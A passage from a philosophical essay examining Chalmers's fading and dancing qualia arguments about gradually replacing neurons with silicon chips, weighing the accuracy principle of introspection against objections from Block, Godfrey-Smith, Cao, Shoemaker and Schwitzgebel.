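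An opponent could go further and hold that nobody can believe their experience is vivid unless vivid experience is part of the belief. Joe would then be saying the words without believing them. Strictly, this would satisfy the accuracy principle, since he would have no belief, and so no false belief, about how vivid his experience is. Chalmers could reply with a slightly different claim from 1995, that a conscious being with the right concepts is "at least capable of forming reasonable judgments about those experiences". Joe would lack that capacity, because he could never form the belief that his experience is faint. But he would no longer be massively mistaken, and it is easier to accept that a rational person cannot form a belief than that he is sincerely wrong about how a shirt looks to him.

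### Could any other material do the same job?

So far, each chip is assumed to do exactly what its neuron did. Godfrey-Smith, Cao and Block doubt that anything except a living neuron could do this. Pober and Schwitzgebel agree, even while defending the view that consciousness can arise in very different materials.

A chip that replaced a neuron would have to do more than handle signals sent across synapses, the junctions between cells. Neurons can also signal with nitric oxide, a gas that passes freely through cell membranes and acts on structures inside the cells it reaches. A chip among living neurons would have to release the right amount at the right moment and respond properly to what its neighbours released. Once the neighbours were chips too, they wouldn't need the gas itself, but reproducing its effects would require calculating how far it would have spread and what it would have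 changed inside every cell within reach, including cells with no synapse connecting them to the source.

A chip would need to copy much else too. Pober and Schwitzgebel mention the tens of thousands of ion channels in a cell's membrane, which are sensitive to different chemicals, and the lengths of a neuron's branches, which affect when its signals arrive. Blood flow also matters, and many changes build up inside a cell without making it fire at the time. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, treats internal changes as part of a unit's output because they alter how it will respond later. A chip that did not track these changes could match its neuron's firing for an afternoon and still respond incorrectly a month later.

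Although a computer could in theory simulate all this chemistry, Cao argues that simulating even one interaction between two proteins, for less than a millisecond, takes an enormous amount of computation. She suggests that these demands can add up until the laws of nature rule out a simulation in the time and space available. *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* makes a similar argument from the trade-offs between energy and information processing.

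In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, Godfrey-Smith applies the objection to fading. Living cells' own activity keeps changing how they respond, whereas engineers design computer parts not to change with use unless a program requires it. He argues that as silicon replaces neurons, the person's brain works more and more differently, and the person "must behave more and more differently as well". He sees no reason to assume that the resulting system would have human experience.

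Godfrey-Smith's objection is different from Searle's. The blog post *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* separates people who think computers couldn't do what conscious animals do from people who think computers could do it, at least in broad outline, but still be made of the wrong stuff. It places Godfrey-Smith in the first group, Searle in the second and Block partly in both. Someone who objects only to the stuff has to say what happens to Joe. Godfrey-Smith can reply that no one will ever be in Joe's position, because Joe is by definition a perfect functional match.

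What an imperfect partial upload would say depends on where the mismatches are. If chips in the driver's visual areas responded too weakly to colour, her experience of colour and her ability to sort socks might decline together, and she could truthfully complain that reds looked washed out. If the mismatches mainly affected how she judges her own experience, she might insist that nothing was wrong, but that would be a malfunction, which the accuracy principle doesn't cover. In both cases, consciousness could fade without a healthy person being badly wrong about it.

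The mismatches might also be too slight to affect what she says. Suppose a billion chips each go wrong once in every million signals. Each time all the chips sent a signal, about a thousand signals would be wrong. This might make no difference to her conversation because, as Godfrey-Smith points out, living brains rely on networks with many redundancies and small effects. She might answer the optician a few milliseconds late or occasionally choose a different word, but otherwise report what she would have reported anyway.

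Chalmers answers the whole objection by saying that his principle of organizational invariance applies only if the silicon brain has the same organization as the original, so a silicon brain that doesn't cannot be a counterexample. He gives the same answer to another of Searle's suggestions, that the patient might gradually become paralyzed as the chips went in. Cao agrees that her argument is compatible with the principle, since she asks only whether other materials could have the same organization. Chalmers adds that gradual replacement must be possible between some pairs of systems, and that it would be arbitrary for the principle to hold only for those systems.

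This answer protects the principle but may leave few cases where it applies. Chalmers could account for nitric oxide by describing the brain in more detail, counting patches of fluid as components along with cells. But the more detailed the description, the fewer materials can match it. If only living neurons can, the principle applies only to living brains and implies nothing about silicon.

The feasibility objection has a weakness too. Godfrey-Smith holds that differences inside the system matter for experience, and that differences in behaviour are merely their consequences. He claims only that behaviour would differ at some level of detail, so the differences might be tiny. Suppose that countless small mismatches gradually take away the driver's experience, while she still reasons well, sorts socks and calls the card bright red, though a few milliseconds late. She is not a perfect functional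 match for her original self, but she is almost as wrong about her experience as Joe would be. To avoid this result, an opponent has to expect mismatches large enough to change what she says about her experience, or explain why someone who reasons so well is malfunctioning.

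## Whether a healthy mind must judge its own experience correctly

Chalmers dismisses partial uploads like Joe because they would be exceptions to the accuracy principle. According to this principle, a conscious being is not systematically wrong about its current experience if it is rational, attends to that experience, has the concepts needed to judge it, and is not malfunctioning.

The qualifications exclude errors that everyone agrees can happen. A student absorbed in an exam may say that he has no headache, then notice when he puts down his pen that his head has been hurting for some time. A newborn baby feels pain but has no concept of pain, so it makes no judgement about it. Some patients who have gone blind insist that they can see, and Chalmers sets them aside as not fully rational. He remarks that someone whose belief-forming mechanisms are damaged might just as well believe that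 he is Napoleon. The word "systematically" allows for occasional errors.

The requirement about concepts also limits how fine a judgement the principle covers. Block (2023), in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, notes that people with perfect pitch can recognize fewer than 100 pitches but distinguish more than a thousand. A piano tuner may therefore hear a note clearly but have no concept of its exact pitch, and the principle doesn't require him to identify it. The principle does cover coarser judgements, such as whether the piano sounds loud or whether two notes sound different, and Joe gets these wrong.

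Chalmers states the principle at two different strengths. When he describes the evidence, he writes that conscious beings are "generally capable of forming accurate judgments about their experience". When he answers the objection about blind patients, he claims that no rational system with unimpaired cognitive mechanisms can be massively mistaken about its experience. A claim about what is generally true allows exceptions, just as birds can generally fly but penguins can't. To dismiss Joe, Chalmers needs the stronger claim, or at least good reason to think that a healthy being so wrong about itself is very unlikely.

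### What familiar cases can show

As Mogensen emphasizes, Chalmers offers the principle as an empirical regularity that we learn from observing ourselves and other people. He does not claim that it is true by definition. The best support for the principle comes from ordinary cases in which experience fades.

As people fall asleep, their abilities and their confidence that they are alert decline along with their experience. Chalmers takes such cases to show that consciousness and cognition change together, and he sees no reason to think that consciousness is "such an ill-behaved phenomenon" that it would stop matching what a person thinks and does.

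Falling asleep also changes the biology of the brain. Neurons fire in different patterns, and the mix of chemicals around them changes. A functionalist can say that a drowsy woman's experience fades because her brain's organization changes, while a biological theorist can say that it fades because experience consists in a certain activity of living cells, which decreases as she falls asleep. Both views predict the same decline, so to choose between them we would need a case in which the material changed but the organization didn't. Joe is such a case, but no one like him has ever been observed.

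A post on the philosophy blog Vacchablogga compares Chalmers's accuracy principle with a more modest one that covers only beings who have always been made of the same material as humans. Everyone whose self-knowledge we have been able to assess has had a brain made of living cells, so their accuracy supports the modest principle as strongly as it supports Chalmers's. Similarly, testing a glue only on wood gives good evidence that it holds wood but much less that it holds glass.

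Testing partial uploads would not help. Let R be a patient's report, after the surgeons have replaced half her brain, that everything looks as vivid as ever. The accuracy principle predicts R because it implies that her experience is still vivid. The modest principle, combined with the view that silicon feels nothing, predicts R because her organization will make her say it whatever she experiences. So

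P(R | accuracy principle) = P(R | modest rival) = 1,

and hearing the report should leave anyone's relative confidence in the two principles where it was. The same is true of ten thousand such reports. Chalmers admits that there would be no point in performing the experiment, because we know what he would report. But he also predicts that he would come out of it more convinced than before, with evidence that would be "hard to seriously dispute". If everyone knows in advance what he will say on either hypothesis, his saying it should not convince anybody.

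Vacchablogga allows, as a possible exception, that the patient's experiences might be evidence for her during the operation, even if no one else can share them. But she could not keep that evidence, because she would end up with the same judgements however much her experience had faded.

### Checking reports against reports

It is surprisingly hard to show that even ordinary people judge their experience accurately. A nurse can check one thermometer against another, but to check whether Dave is right that the crowd sounds deafening to him, we would need to know how it sounds to him, and we learn that mainly by asking him. Vacchablogga argues that checking one's own experience is hardly better, because a person who judges her experience to be red, looks again, and confirms that it is red has used introspection to check introspection.

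A person's judgements about his own experience can be checked indirectly. If a man says at one o'clock that the noon bell sounded deafening, and a minute later says that it sounded faint, at least one of his judgements is wrong. If his answers never conflict, that is weak evidence that he is reliable. Behaviour can also count against what someone says, as when a patient screams and claims to feel nothing unpleasant. But Joe would pass both tests, because he would describe the noise the same way each time and wince at it exactly as Dave does. The tests cannot detect a loss of experience that leaves a person's judgements and behaviour unchanged.

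Some philosophers doubt that ordinary introspection is very reliable. Schwitzgebel (2008), in the *Philosophical Review*, asks why there are no sceptics who think we are as much in the dark about our own current experience as about anything else, or "perhaps even more in the dark". *Introspective Insecurity* replies that his case for pessimism falls short in several ways, and suggests that some kinds of experience are harder to introspect than others. This helps Chalmers, because he can choose his examples from the easier kinds. A person may reasonably be unsure how detailed the edge of her visual field is, but it is harder to believe that she could be wrong about whether her head is throbbing.

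It would be more troubling for Chalmers if healthy people had experiences they couldn't judge at all. Phillips writes in *In defense of a distinction* that Block has argued that very brief visual memories are often conscious even though their contents are not available for reasoning or report. Mogensen adds that if activity in a small region at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience, as some neuroscientists think, introspection may miss some of that experience even when nothing has gone wrong. But neither suggestion describes a case like Joe's. Someone who forms no belief about a letter that flashed past him is missing some information about his experience, whereas Joe sincerely holds a definite belief about the noise and is wrong.

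Neuroscience might be able to detect experience that people cannot report. Block, in *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience*, proposes starting with clear cases, in which people are completely confident about their experience and we have no reason to doubt them. Researchers would identify the kind of neural activity that underlies experience in those cases, then look for it in parts of the brain whose workings people cannot report. This might work in living brains, but to apply it to Joe, researchers would first have to decide whether to define that kind of activity as a pattern in neurons, which his silicon parts lack, or as the pattern alone, which they have. The clear cases don't settle this, since they involve both neurons and the pattern. Phillips, in *The methodological puzzle of phenomenal consciousness*, describes the related but more general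 problem of how to establish by experiment whether experience is tied to a person's access to it.

The familiar cases therefore give reasonable support to an accuracy principle for living brains, at least for simple judgements about pain, loudness and colour. Chalmers needs a further reason to extend the principle to a brain that is half silicon.

Rationality alone does not support the principle that a healthy mind must judge its own experience correctly. Vacchablogga points out that if someone secretly removed a person's brain overnight and connected it to a computer that fed it false signals, she would be as rational as she was the day before but wrong about nearly everything around her. Her surroundings would have changed while her reasoning stayed the same. If experience depends partly on what the brain is made of, it could change in the same way. So a defender of the principle has to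 explain why a person's experience should be harder to get wrong than her surroundings.

### Acquaintance and self-blindness

Many philosophers have given such an explanation by appealing to acquaintance, a direct awareness that a person is supposed to have of her own experience. The driver learns that a tyre is flat from the steering, the noise and some inference, any of which could mislead her. On this view, when she has a toothache, nothing comes between her and the ache that could mislead her in the same way.

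If this is right, Joe is acquainted with the distant rumble he hears, not with a deafening roar, since he has no such experience. As shown earlier, he can form the true belief that the crowd sounds like *this* to him. But being aware of an experience is different from classifying it correctly. A woman who glances at a speckled hen may be directly aware of the whole pattern as it appears to her and still misjudge how many speckles she seemed to see. Joe could likewise be acquainted with the rumble and misjudge it as deafening. His mistake is far cruder than hers, but acquaintance doesn't explain why subtle mistakes should be possible and crude ones impossible.

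Chalmers thinks that acquaintance also gives a person evidence about their experience, which a functional duplicate without the experience would lack. This creates a problem for his description of Joe as rational. If Joe's evidence includes a faint rumble, he believes something that his best evidence contradicts. One might then say that he isn't fully rational, in which case the accuracy principle doesn't apply to him. Chalmers can reply that by "rational" he means that Joe draws sensible conclusions from his other judgements, as Dave does. Joe is clearly rational in this sense, but acquaintance then gives no reason to expect that such rationality will make him right about how the crowd sounds.

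Sydney Shoemaker, an American philosopher, defended a closer connection between experience and self-knowledge. In lectures published in 1994, he asked whether anyone could be self-blind. A self-blind person would be rational and intelligent and would have ordinary concepts of mental states such as pain and belief. But he could learn about his own mental states only in the ways other people learn about them, such as by observing his behavior.

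Shoemaker argued that a self-blind person could not exist. Imagine a supposedly self-blind man with a bad headache. He dislikes how he feels, wants it to stop, and understands what headaches are and what people do about them. Since he is rational, he will take an aspirin, lie down in a dark room, and tell his doctor that his head hurts when she asks. He will behave just like a man who knows he has a headache, and for the same reasons, so it seems there is nothing his ignorance could consist in. Shoemaker concluded that, for someone with normal rationality and the right concepts, being in pain already involves knowing about it.

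If Shoemaker is right in general, Joe seems impossible. Joe takes two aspirin because Dave would, even though he feels only a mild twinge. A rational man should know that the twinge is mild and not take any.

The biological theorist can reply that Shoemaker's argument concerns pains that have their usual effects. It relies on a bad headache leading a rational person to want relief and to act accordingly. Joe feels only a twinge, but his brain's organization makes him behave as if he had a bad headache. The theorist thinks silicon could separate feeling from effects in exactly this way. To show that it could not, Shoemaker would have to assume that how a pain feels always goes with what it does, which is roughly what the argument about Joe is meant to prove. The argument against self-blindness is therefore strong against someone who thinks a normal person could have normal pains without knowing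 it, but weak against someone who thinks Joe's pains are not normal.

The idea that an experience must be available to the person who has it may still be partly right. In their *Introduction* to a volume on Block's work, Pautz and Stoljar quote his discussion of GK, a patient with a brain injury. When GK is shown a face on his left and another object on his right, he claims not to see the face, but a brain area that responds to faces is almost as active as when he reports seeing one. Block wonders whether GK has an experience of the face that he cannot know about, and asks, "What would make it his experience?" This question is easier to answer for Joe. The rumble is his because he can attend to it, however badly he describes it, whereas GK does not seem able to attend to the face at all.

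### Dancing qualia

Chalmers also argues that we could not give up the principle without losing confidence in our own self-knowledge. He develops this argument with the backup circuit thought experiment, in which flipping a switch changes his experience of the apple on his desk from red to blue, and he notices nothing. He calls this case "dancing qualia" because his experiences dance back and forth as he flips the switch.

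The case starts from the supposition that his silicon isomorph sees blue where he sees red. Chalmers imagines a series of brains with 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 per cent silicon, which gives ten steps from red to blue. Let D be the difference between the two experiences, and let d₁ to d₁₀ be the differences between neighbouring brains in the series. Since

D ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₀,

at least one step must be as large as D/10. Suppose, for illustration, that red and blue are 100 barely noticeable differences apart. Then some neighbouring pair must differ by at least ten of them, which anyone could easily see if both experiences occurred in the same person. The two brains differ in the material of only a tenth of their parts, which is why the backup circuit need be no bigger than that. Chalmers treats the resulting change as one from red to blue because it makes the case easier to picture.

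He keeps the circuit small because, if the switch replaced half his brain at once, one might say that it created a new person, who would unsurprisingly notice no change. If it replaces only a tenth of the brain, it is much more natural to say that one person has both experiences, a moment apart.

If silicon caused his experience to fade, the same switch could make it alternate between vivid and tepid. So the thought experiment counts against unconscious uploads as well as against uploads who see different colours. In each case, a rational person paying full attention would miss a striking change in his own experience. Chalmers allows that this is just about conceivable, but thinks we have no more reason to take it seriously than the idea that the world came into existence five minutes ago.

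The argument doesn't cover every change. If switching circuits only changed his experience from dark red to a slightly darker red, no one would expect him to notice. He might also miss a change at the edge of his visual field, where he wasn't paying attention. Chalmers concedes both points but thinks neither leads to an attractive theory. It would be odd if the colours at the edge of his vision depended on whether the circuit was made of silicon or neurons, but stopped depending on it as soon as he paid attention to them.

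In *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, Schwitzgebel (2010) does not find the result absurd. He argues that if the parts of the brain that judge experience receive exactly the same signals before and after the switch, we should expect them to miss the difference. Chalmers would agree that they must miss it. The two philosophers disagree about whether experience could really change while those signals stayed the same, and imagining the switch doesn't settle that question.

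In 1995, Chalmers thought that dancing qualia were "an order of magnitude more difficult to accept" than fading qualia. But Mogensen reports that Chalmers later ranked the fading argument as the stronger of the two, in a note to his 2010 book *The Character of Consciousness*. One reason to favour the later ranking is that noticing a switch requires memory, as noticing any change does, whereas in the fading case Joe misjudges a noise while he is hearing it.

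### Whether our own experience might be changing unnoticed

Chalmers worries that if dancing qualia were possible, they might be happening to us all the time. The details of a living brain change from moment to moment as cells replace their molecules and atoms move about. Evolution has presumably made the brain's functional properties fairly stable, since our survival depends on them, but there would be no selection pressure to stabilize properties that make no functional difference. If the colour of an experience depended on those properties, a red traffic light might flicker between red and blue in every driver's experience, and no driver would report it.

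We ordinarily dismiss the idea that our experiences are changing without our knowledge because we assume that we would notice. A biological theorist can't rely on that assumption if she accepts that Chalmers, in his dancing qualia thought experiment, could fail to notice his own experience changing. She needs another reason to think that the traffic light looks steady to her.

Her best reply is that experience depends on only some properties of neurons. Mogensen describes a theory on which consciousness is a certain organization of neural tissue, much as water is the liquid phase of H₂O. The water in a river constantly flows away, but more H₂O replaces it, so the river is still made of water. Likewise, a neuron can exchange its molecules over the years and still be a neuron. If experience depends on the cells being neurons, normal molecular changes should not affect the driver's experience,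 but replacing the cells with silicon could.

Chalmers seems to go too far in thinking that functional organization is the only principled place to draw the line. The line between H₂O and other liquids is also principled, and it has nothing to do with functional organization. But chemists can explain why water behaves as it does by describing its molecules, whereas no one can yet explain which property of neurons makes them suitable for producing experience, or show that this property stays constant from one minute to the next. So the worry about dancing qualia in ordinary life does not refute the biological view, but it raises a question that the biological theorist cannot fully answer.

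### The charge of coincidence

A closely related objection concerns the accuracy of ordinary reports. The functional organization of the driver's brain causes her to say that a light looks red, and the same organization would cause a silicon copy of her to say so too. According to the biological view, the light really looks red to her only because her brain is made of the right material. Her report and her experience therefore seem to have different causes, and it would be a remarkable coincidence that they agree in her case and in everyone else's.

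Shoemaker raised a version of this problem in 1975. He argued that if a state with no feeling could do everything that a pain does, the feeling of pain would make no difference to what anyone believed, and no one could know that they had it. A reader commenting on Mogensen's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum argues similarly that introspection responds only to functional details that a brain and its simulation share, so the brain's introspection is no better evidence of consciousness than the simulation's. The commenter connects this with an argument that Chalmers has discussed, and is inclined to accept illusionism, the view that experience as philosophers usually describe it only seems to exist.

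A physicalist who holds a biological view can deny that there are two sources, and say that the driver's experience of red is a certain activity in the driver's neurons, which causes the driver to say "red". The report agrees with the experience because the experience causes it. Silicon chips would produce the same report in another way. Similarly, a woman who hears her doorbell and believes that someone is at the door is usually right, because it is usually a visitor who rings the bell. If a wiring fault rang it, she would be wrong, but that wouldn't make it a coincidence that she was right the other times.

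The objection has more force against a dualist who thinks that experience has no effects. On that view, the driver would have called the light red whatever she experienced, and only some law of nature can explain why she is right. Chalmers could have the same problem, because his principle of organizational invariance allows experience to be something beyond the right organization that always comes with it. If experience has no effects, he also needs a law to make reports match it. His advantage is that his law applies to silicon as well as neurons, so the match never fails.

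As the reply about the doorbell illustrates, a process can be reliable in normal conditions and fail in abnormal ones. A bathroom scale that is accurate on Earth would show about 10 kilograms for a 60-kilogram woman on the Moon, but that is no reason for her to distrust it at home. Similarly, the driver can accept that introspection would mislead her after the operation and still trust it today.

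But she can't independently check whether introspection works in her present condition. She can compare the scale's reading with other things she knows about her weight, but she has no other measurement of her experience. Vacchablogga considers several ways to rule out that living neurons are themselves a misleading material, and finds none satisfactory. Evolution could not have favoured accurate introspection over a functionally identical but mistaken kind, because both lead to the same behaviour and the same number of children. If functionalism is false, we also have no idea how to find out what proportion of materials support experience, so we can't argue that most do and that we would therefore have had to be very unlucky to be made of one that doesn't.

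The driver might answer that her toothache itself is her evidence. If acquaintance with the ache gives her evidence, she has a reason to believe in it that a being without the ache would lack, even though both would say the same words. This is a respectable answer to the sceptic, and a biological theorist can adopt it as easily as Chalmers can. But it doesn't let her tell, from what she is inclined to judge, that she isn't in Joe's position. Few people would conclude from this that their toothaches are illusory, just as few conclude from stories about brains in vats that the objects around them are. The sceptical argument makes the biological view less comfortable but doesn't show that it is false.

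Vacchablogga suggests that the discomfort may still justify using the accuracy principle for some purposes. Anyone developing a theory of consciousness has to rely on what people know about their own experience, so it makes sense to assume that such knowledge is possible. But it would be a mistake to rely on the same assumption when deciding whether to upload. Suppose a chemist can make progress on a drug only by assuming something about how the body absorbs it, and the drug is safe if the assumption is true. She may have good reason to work on that basis, but nobody should take the drug until someone has tested it. The schoolteacher deciding whether to let surgeons replace her neurons is in the position of someone asked to take the untested drug.

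### What counts as a malfunction

The accuracy principle applies only to beings with no malfunction, and Chalmers and Block disagree about whether Joe has one. Chalmers writes that Joe's processes are "functioning as well as mine", since he and Joe are functionally isomorphic. Joe talks sensibly, his beliefs are as well connected as anyone's, and no psychiatric disorder distorts his thinking. If he did have a malfunction, no doctor could detect it.

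Block objects, in Mogensen's summary, that it is natural to say something is wrong with Joe, because the processes he uses to judge his own experience are completely misfiring. Chalmers replies that a functional isomorph must be as healthy as the original. This assumes that proper functioning depends only on functional organization, and Block thinks the assumption begs the question. He is asking whether something important could go wrong in Joe without any change in his organization, and Chalmers has defined "malfunction" so that the answer is no.

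According to Pautz and Stoljar, Block accepts that the right functional organization and connections to the world are enough for beliefs and desires, even in a robot controlled by a billion people with radios, but denies that they are enough for experience. On this view, Joe really believes that his head is throbbing when he has only a twinge. Block therefore cannot deny that Joe has false beliefs, and has to explain how a man who reasons so well can be so wrong. His explanation is a fault in introspection.

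"Completely misfiring" probably overstates the fault. Suppose the crowd goes quiet for a free throw. Joe judges that the noise has died down, as Dave does, and the distant rumble Joe experiences presumably dies down too. His judgements may track changes in his experience quite well while exaggerating its strength throughout, like a scale that adds twenty kilograms to every reading. But when his experience has lost a distinction altogether, as when green and brown socks both look grey to him, nothing in it corresponds to the difference he claims to see, so his judgements have nothing to track.

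A faulty doorbell and a scale on the Moon both mislead their owners, but only the doorbell is broken. An electrician could find its fault by testing the wiring. The scale works as it did on Earth, and only its surroundings have changed. Joe is like the doorbell in that something inside him has changed, but like the scale in that no test of how his parts work would reveal the change. The ordinary distinction between working and not working wasn't meant for a case like this, so we can't use it to decide whether Joe has a malfunction.

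Both ways of defining malfunction create a problem for the accuracy principle. If any badly mistaken introspection counts as malfunctioning, the principle is almost trivially true. It then means only that people are not systematically wrong about their experience unless their way of judging it has gone systematically wrong, which cannot rule Joe out. If malfunction depends only on functional organization, the principle does rule him out, but then it needs evidence. All the healthy people we know have both normal organization and brains made of living cells, so their accuracy gives us no more reason to define health by organization alone than by organization together with the right material.

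Chalmers could avoid the argument over the word by dropping it and saying that no conscious being who reasons, remembers and perceives as well as a healthy person is systematically wrong about its own experience. This version clearly covers Joe and does not beg the question, but an opponent would ask why she should believe it. Mogensen lists several philosophers willing to reject Chalmers's assumptions about introspection, including Block, Schwitzgebel and Jonathan Birch.

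Mogensen is more sympathetic. He thinks Block's complaint is understandable and that Chalmers's assumptions about introspection need to be made clearer and "put on a firmer basis". But he also thinks there is obviously something "intuitively bizarre" about Joe, and he would not be surprised if someone found a way to repair the argument. He therefore tries to keep the accuracy principle in his own response to Chalmers.

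One could try to repair the argument by appealing to simplicity, since a principle about all rational conscious beings is simpler than one restricted to beings made of living cells, and we often prefer simpler generalizations when the evidence fits both. But as Vacchablogga observes, functionalism is also simpler than a view that makes an exception for silicon. If simplicity is enough to settle the question, it supports functionalism directly, and Joe's mistake adds nothing to the argument. A better repair would have to explain what is wrong with supposing that Joe is mistaken, using reasons acceptable to someone who already doubts that silicon can feel.

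## How introspection could miss the fading, and what the upload's testimony is worth

Schwitzgebel (2024) offers a deliberately simple model of how someone could make Joe's mistake. In the model, a single part of the brain, the introspection module, makes all judgements about experience. Schwitzgebel places it in the pineal gland for concreteness. The module sends queries to other parts of the brain and bases its judgements on the replies.

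Suppose the bus driver stops at a red light and wonders how it looks to her. Her introspection module sends a query to her visual areas, they send back a signal, the "red" reply, and she judges that she is experiencing red. In an ordinary brain the reply is a good guide to her experience, because the neurons that send it also produce the experience. But the module receives only the reply, so if something else sent the same reply without producing the experience, she would make the same judgement.

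### Replacing the visual areas, the module or both

Suppose surgeons replace only the driver's visual areas with silicon chips, and suppose silicon produces no experience. The chips respond to the module's query as the neurons would have, so the module receives the "red" reply. The module is still made of living cells and works perfectly, but it produces the false judgement that she is experiencing red. Anyone who knew how the parts were connected, and knew that silicon produces no experience, would have predicted the mistake.

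The model explains fading in the same way. If the surgeons have replaced half the neurons in her visual areas with chips and the light now looks dull pink to her, the remaining neurons and the chips together still send the signal that used to accompany bright red.

Now suppose they replace only the module. Her living visual areas produce an experience of red and send the usual reply, and the silicon module responds as the old one would have. She says that the light looks red, and she is right, because the experience she is describing occurs entirely in living tissue. But Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, suggest that if introspection has to be a conscious process, she may no longer be introspecting. The driver would then see red and truthfully say so without consciously recognizing that she sees it.

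If the surgeons replace both, silicon visual areas send the "red" reply to a silicon module. She again judges, in the functional sense, that she is experiencing red, and she is wrong for the same reason as when they replaced only the visual areas. She is still a conscious person, and may hear the engine and feel the steering wheel, because other parts of her brain are alive. But if introspection has to be conscious, her false claims about her visual experience don't come from introspection, and she is like Robot as far as sight is concerned.

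The best example for Chalmers's opponent is a driver who has had only her visual areas replaced. She is conscious and her introspection is intact, but she misjudges her visual experience because her introspection receives a misleading signal.

### The red tree

Schwitzgebel compares this kind of error with an ordinary error of sight. Suppose he is looking at a green tree 50 feet away in good light, and his vision is reliable. Someone then replaces it with a red tree and adds a device that converts the red light to green before it reaches his eyes. He judges that the tree is green. His mistake is no surprise, and it doesn't suggest that anything is wrong with his eyes.

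The comparison has limits. The viewer could walk around the device and look at the tree from the other side, but the driver can't get around her own visual areas to inspect her experience. We also understand how a tree could change colour while the light reaching someone's eyes stayed the same. No one understands how an experience could change while every signal in the brain stayed the same, and Chalmers denies that this could happen under our laws of nature. The comparison shows only that if it did happen, we should expect introspection to miss it.

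That conclusion still matters to the neurologist who gave silicon a 60 per cent chance of feeling nothing, sudden disappearance 2 per cent and a mistaken Joe 5 per cent. If silicon feels nothing and consciousness fades, the model makes it practically certain that Joe will be mistaken. To be consistent with her other two figures, her third should therefore be

P(mistaken Joe) = P(silicon feels nothing) − P(sudden disappearance) = 0.60 − 0.02 = 0.58.

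Healthy people's good record doesn't justify her 5 per cent, because the same neurons produce both their experience and their replies. She could still lower her 60 per cent instead, but she would need a better reason than the claim that Joe's mistake would be inexplicable.

### If introspection is not a module

Schwitzgebel calls his model a cartoon and doubts that introspection is nearly so neat. But if judging an experience instead takes activity all over the brain, including in the areas that produce the experience, the driver would still make the same judgements, because that result never depended on where the module was.

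But if the surgeons replaced neurons evenly across the brain, then halfway through, half the cells she uses to judge her experience would be silicon, as would half the cells that produce it. It would no longer be clear that her introspection was healthy and had merely received bad information, and an opponent could no longer point to where the mistake occurs. It would be easier, though, to say that her introspection itself was damaged, as Block says of Joe's.

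A more radical change to the model would make the judgement part of what produces the experience. Schwitzgebel considers an extreme version in which only the module's state matters, so a person whose module registers red experiences red. Replacing the visual areas would then leave the driver's experience intact, because her living module would still register red. Replacing the module might change her experience, but Schwitzgebel argues that she would have no concept or memory with which to notice the difference. He compares this with seeing a shade of maroon, blinking, and then seeing a slightly different shade without realizing it.

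Schwitzgebel acknowledges that a change from red to green is much larger than a change between shades of maroon. People miss the small change because their colour memory is too coarse to record it. But the driver's memory is good enough to distinguish red from green, and she relies on it at every junction. If she missed a change that large, it would be because the change had no effect on her memory at all. That failure would be stranger, and the maroon example does little to make it familiar.

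The extreme version is also a problem for biological theorists. If "registering red" means being in a state with certain causes and effects, then a silicon module registers red too, and its owner must experience red, as Chalmers wants to show. To avoid this conclusion, a biological theorist has to add that only a living module can produce experience by registering red.

The table shows how much of the driver's experience of red would remain after each operation. It assumes that silicon contributes nothing and, in the last column, that the visual areas and the module each contribute half.

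| Parts replaced | Her judgement | Experience left if it depends on the visual areas | Experience left if it depends on the module | Experience left if it depends equally on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Vivid red | Full | Full | Full |
| Visual areas | Vivid red | None | Full | Half |
| Module | Vivid red | Full | None | Half |
| Both | Vivid red | None | None | None |

Her judgement is the same in every row, so she is wrong wherever her experience is less than full. In each of the three versions, at least one operation would lead her into error, though which one varies. If experience depends on both parts, either operation alone leaves her, like Joe, with a faded experience that she describes as vivid.

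Schwitzgebel thinks it is up to Chalmers to show that no such mixture would make introspection unreliable. This is reasonable, since Chalmers claims that the error is too implausible to accept. But every figure in the table depends on the assumption that silicon contributes nothing to experience, so the model is not evidence for that assumption.

### The audience problem

Schwitzgebel's second objection, which he calls the audience problem, does not depend on any model of introspection. An argument has this problem if the doubts it is meant to address also give doubters a reason to reject one of its steps.

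Chalmers is addressing people who already doubt Robot's claim to be vividly conscious. A partial upload with one living neuron left makes the same claim and differs from Robot by only that cell, so it would be odd to believe the upload while doubting Robot.

Consciousness would probably have vanished before that point, so Schwitzgebel considers people nearer the middle of the series. Suppose there are 100 billion neurons to replace. A doubter might think that if Robot is unconscious, so is the person with 70 billion chips, but hesitate to say the same of the person with 69 billion. She doubts what the person with 70 billion chips says about his experience for the same reason she doubts what Robot says. The person with 69 billion is not very different, and his experience might have faded, so it is hard to see why she should be confident in what he says.

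Schwitzgebel describes the situation as symmetrical. The doubter trusts Chalmers's reports about his own experience and could extend that trust forward through the series, one replacement at a time. She could also start from her distrust of Robot and extend it backward. Neither approach has an obvious place to stop, and the thought experiment gives her no reason to prefer one to the other.

Suppose she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that silicon supports full experience, and ignores the small chance of sudden disappearance. Joe's experience is as rich as he says if silicon does support it, and has faded if it doesn't. She should therefore give his report a 50 per cent chance of being true. That figure comes from her opinion of silicon, so she cannot use it as an independent reason to think better of silicon.

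The patient's testimony is more reliable early in the procedure. If surgeons have replaced one neuron in a thousand, a patient who says that everything looks as vivid as before is probably right, or very nearly right, whether or not silicon neurons can support consciousness. For the same reason, his report is almost no evidence about whether they can.

### When an upload only seems to introspect

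One might defend Joe's reports by arguing that introspection cannot be wrong, because a proper introspective judgement contains the experience it is about.

In an earlier post with the same title, Schwitzgebel (2022) argues that this wouldn't help. A doubter who thinks that introspection is infallible will say that if Robot is unconscious, it has no experience to introspect, so some other process must produce its words. She then has to ask whether Joe introspects or whether that other process produces his words too. The two processes have exactly the same causes and effects in the rest of his brain, so she can't tell which one is at work, and the infallibility of introspection doesn't help her much.

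The doubter therefore has a problem on either view of introspection. If introspection can be wrong, she has reason to suspect that Joe's is. If it can't, she has reason to suspect that he isn't introspecting, at least when he says how vivid his experience is.

### Whether being conscious makes Joe more reliable

Chalmers's best reply is that he relies on the accuracy principle, which is about rational conscious beings in general, rather than on Joe's word. Joe's statements matter only because they show what Joe believes.

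This answer also gives the doubter a principled reason to treat Joe and Robot differently, since the principle covers only conscious beings. Alex Popescu, a reader of Schwitzgebel's 2022 post, argues in a comment that since the people Chalmers is addressing accept that partial uploads would be conscious, they will also accept that partial uploads genuinely introspect.

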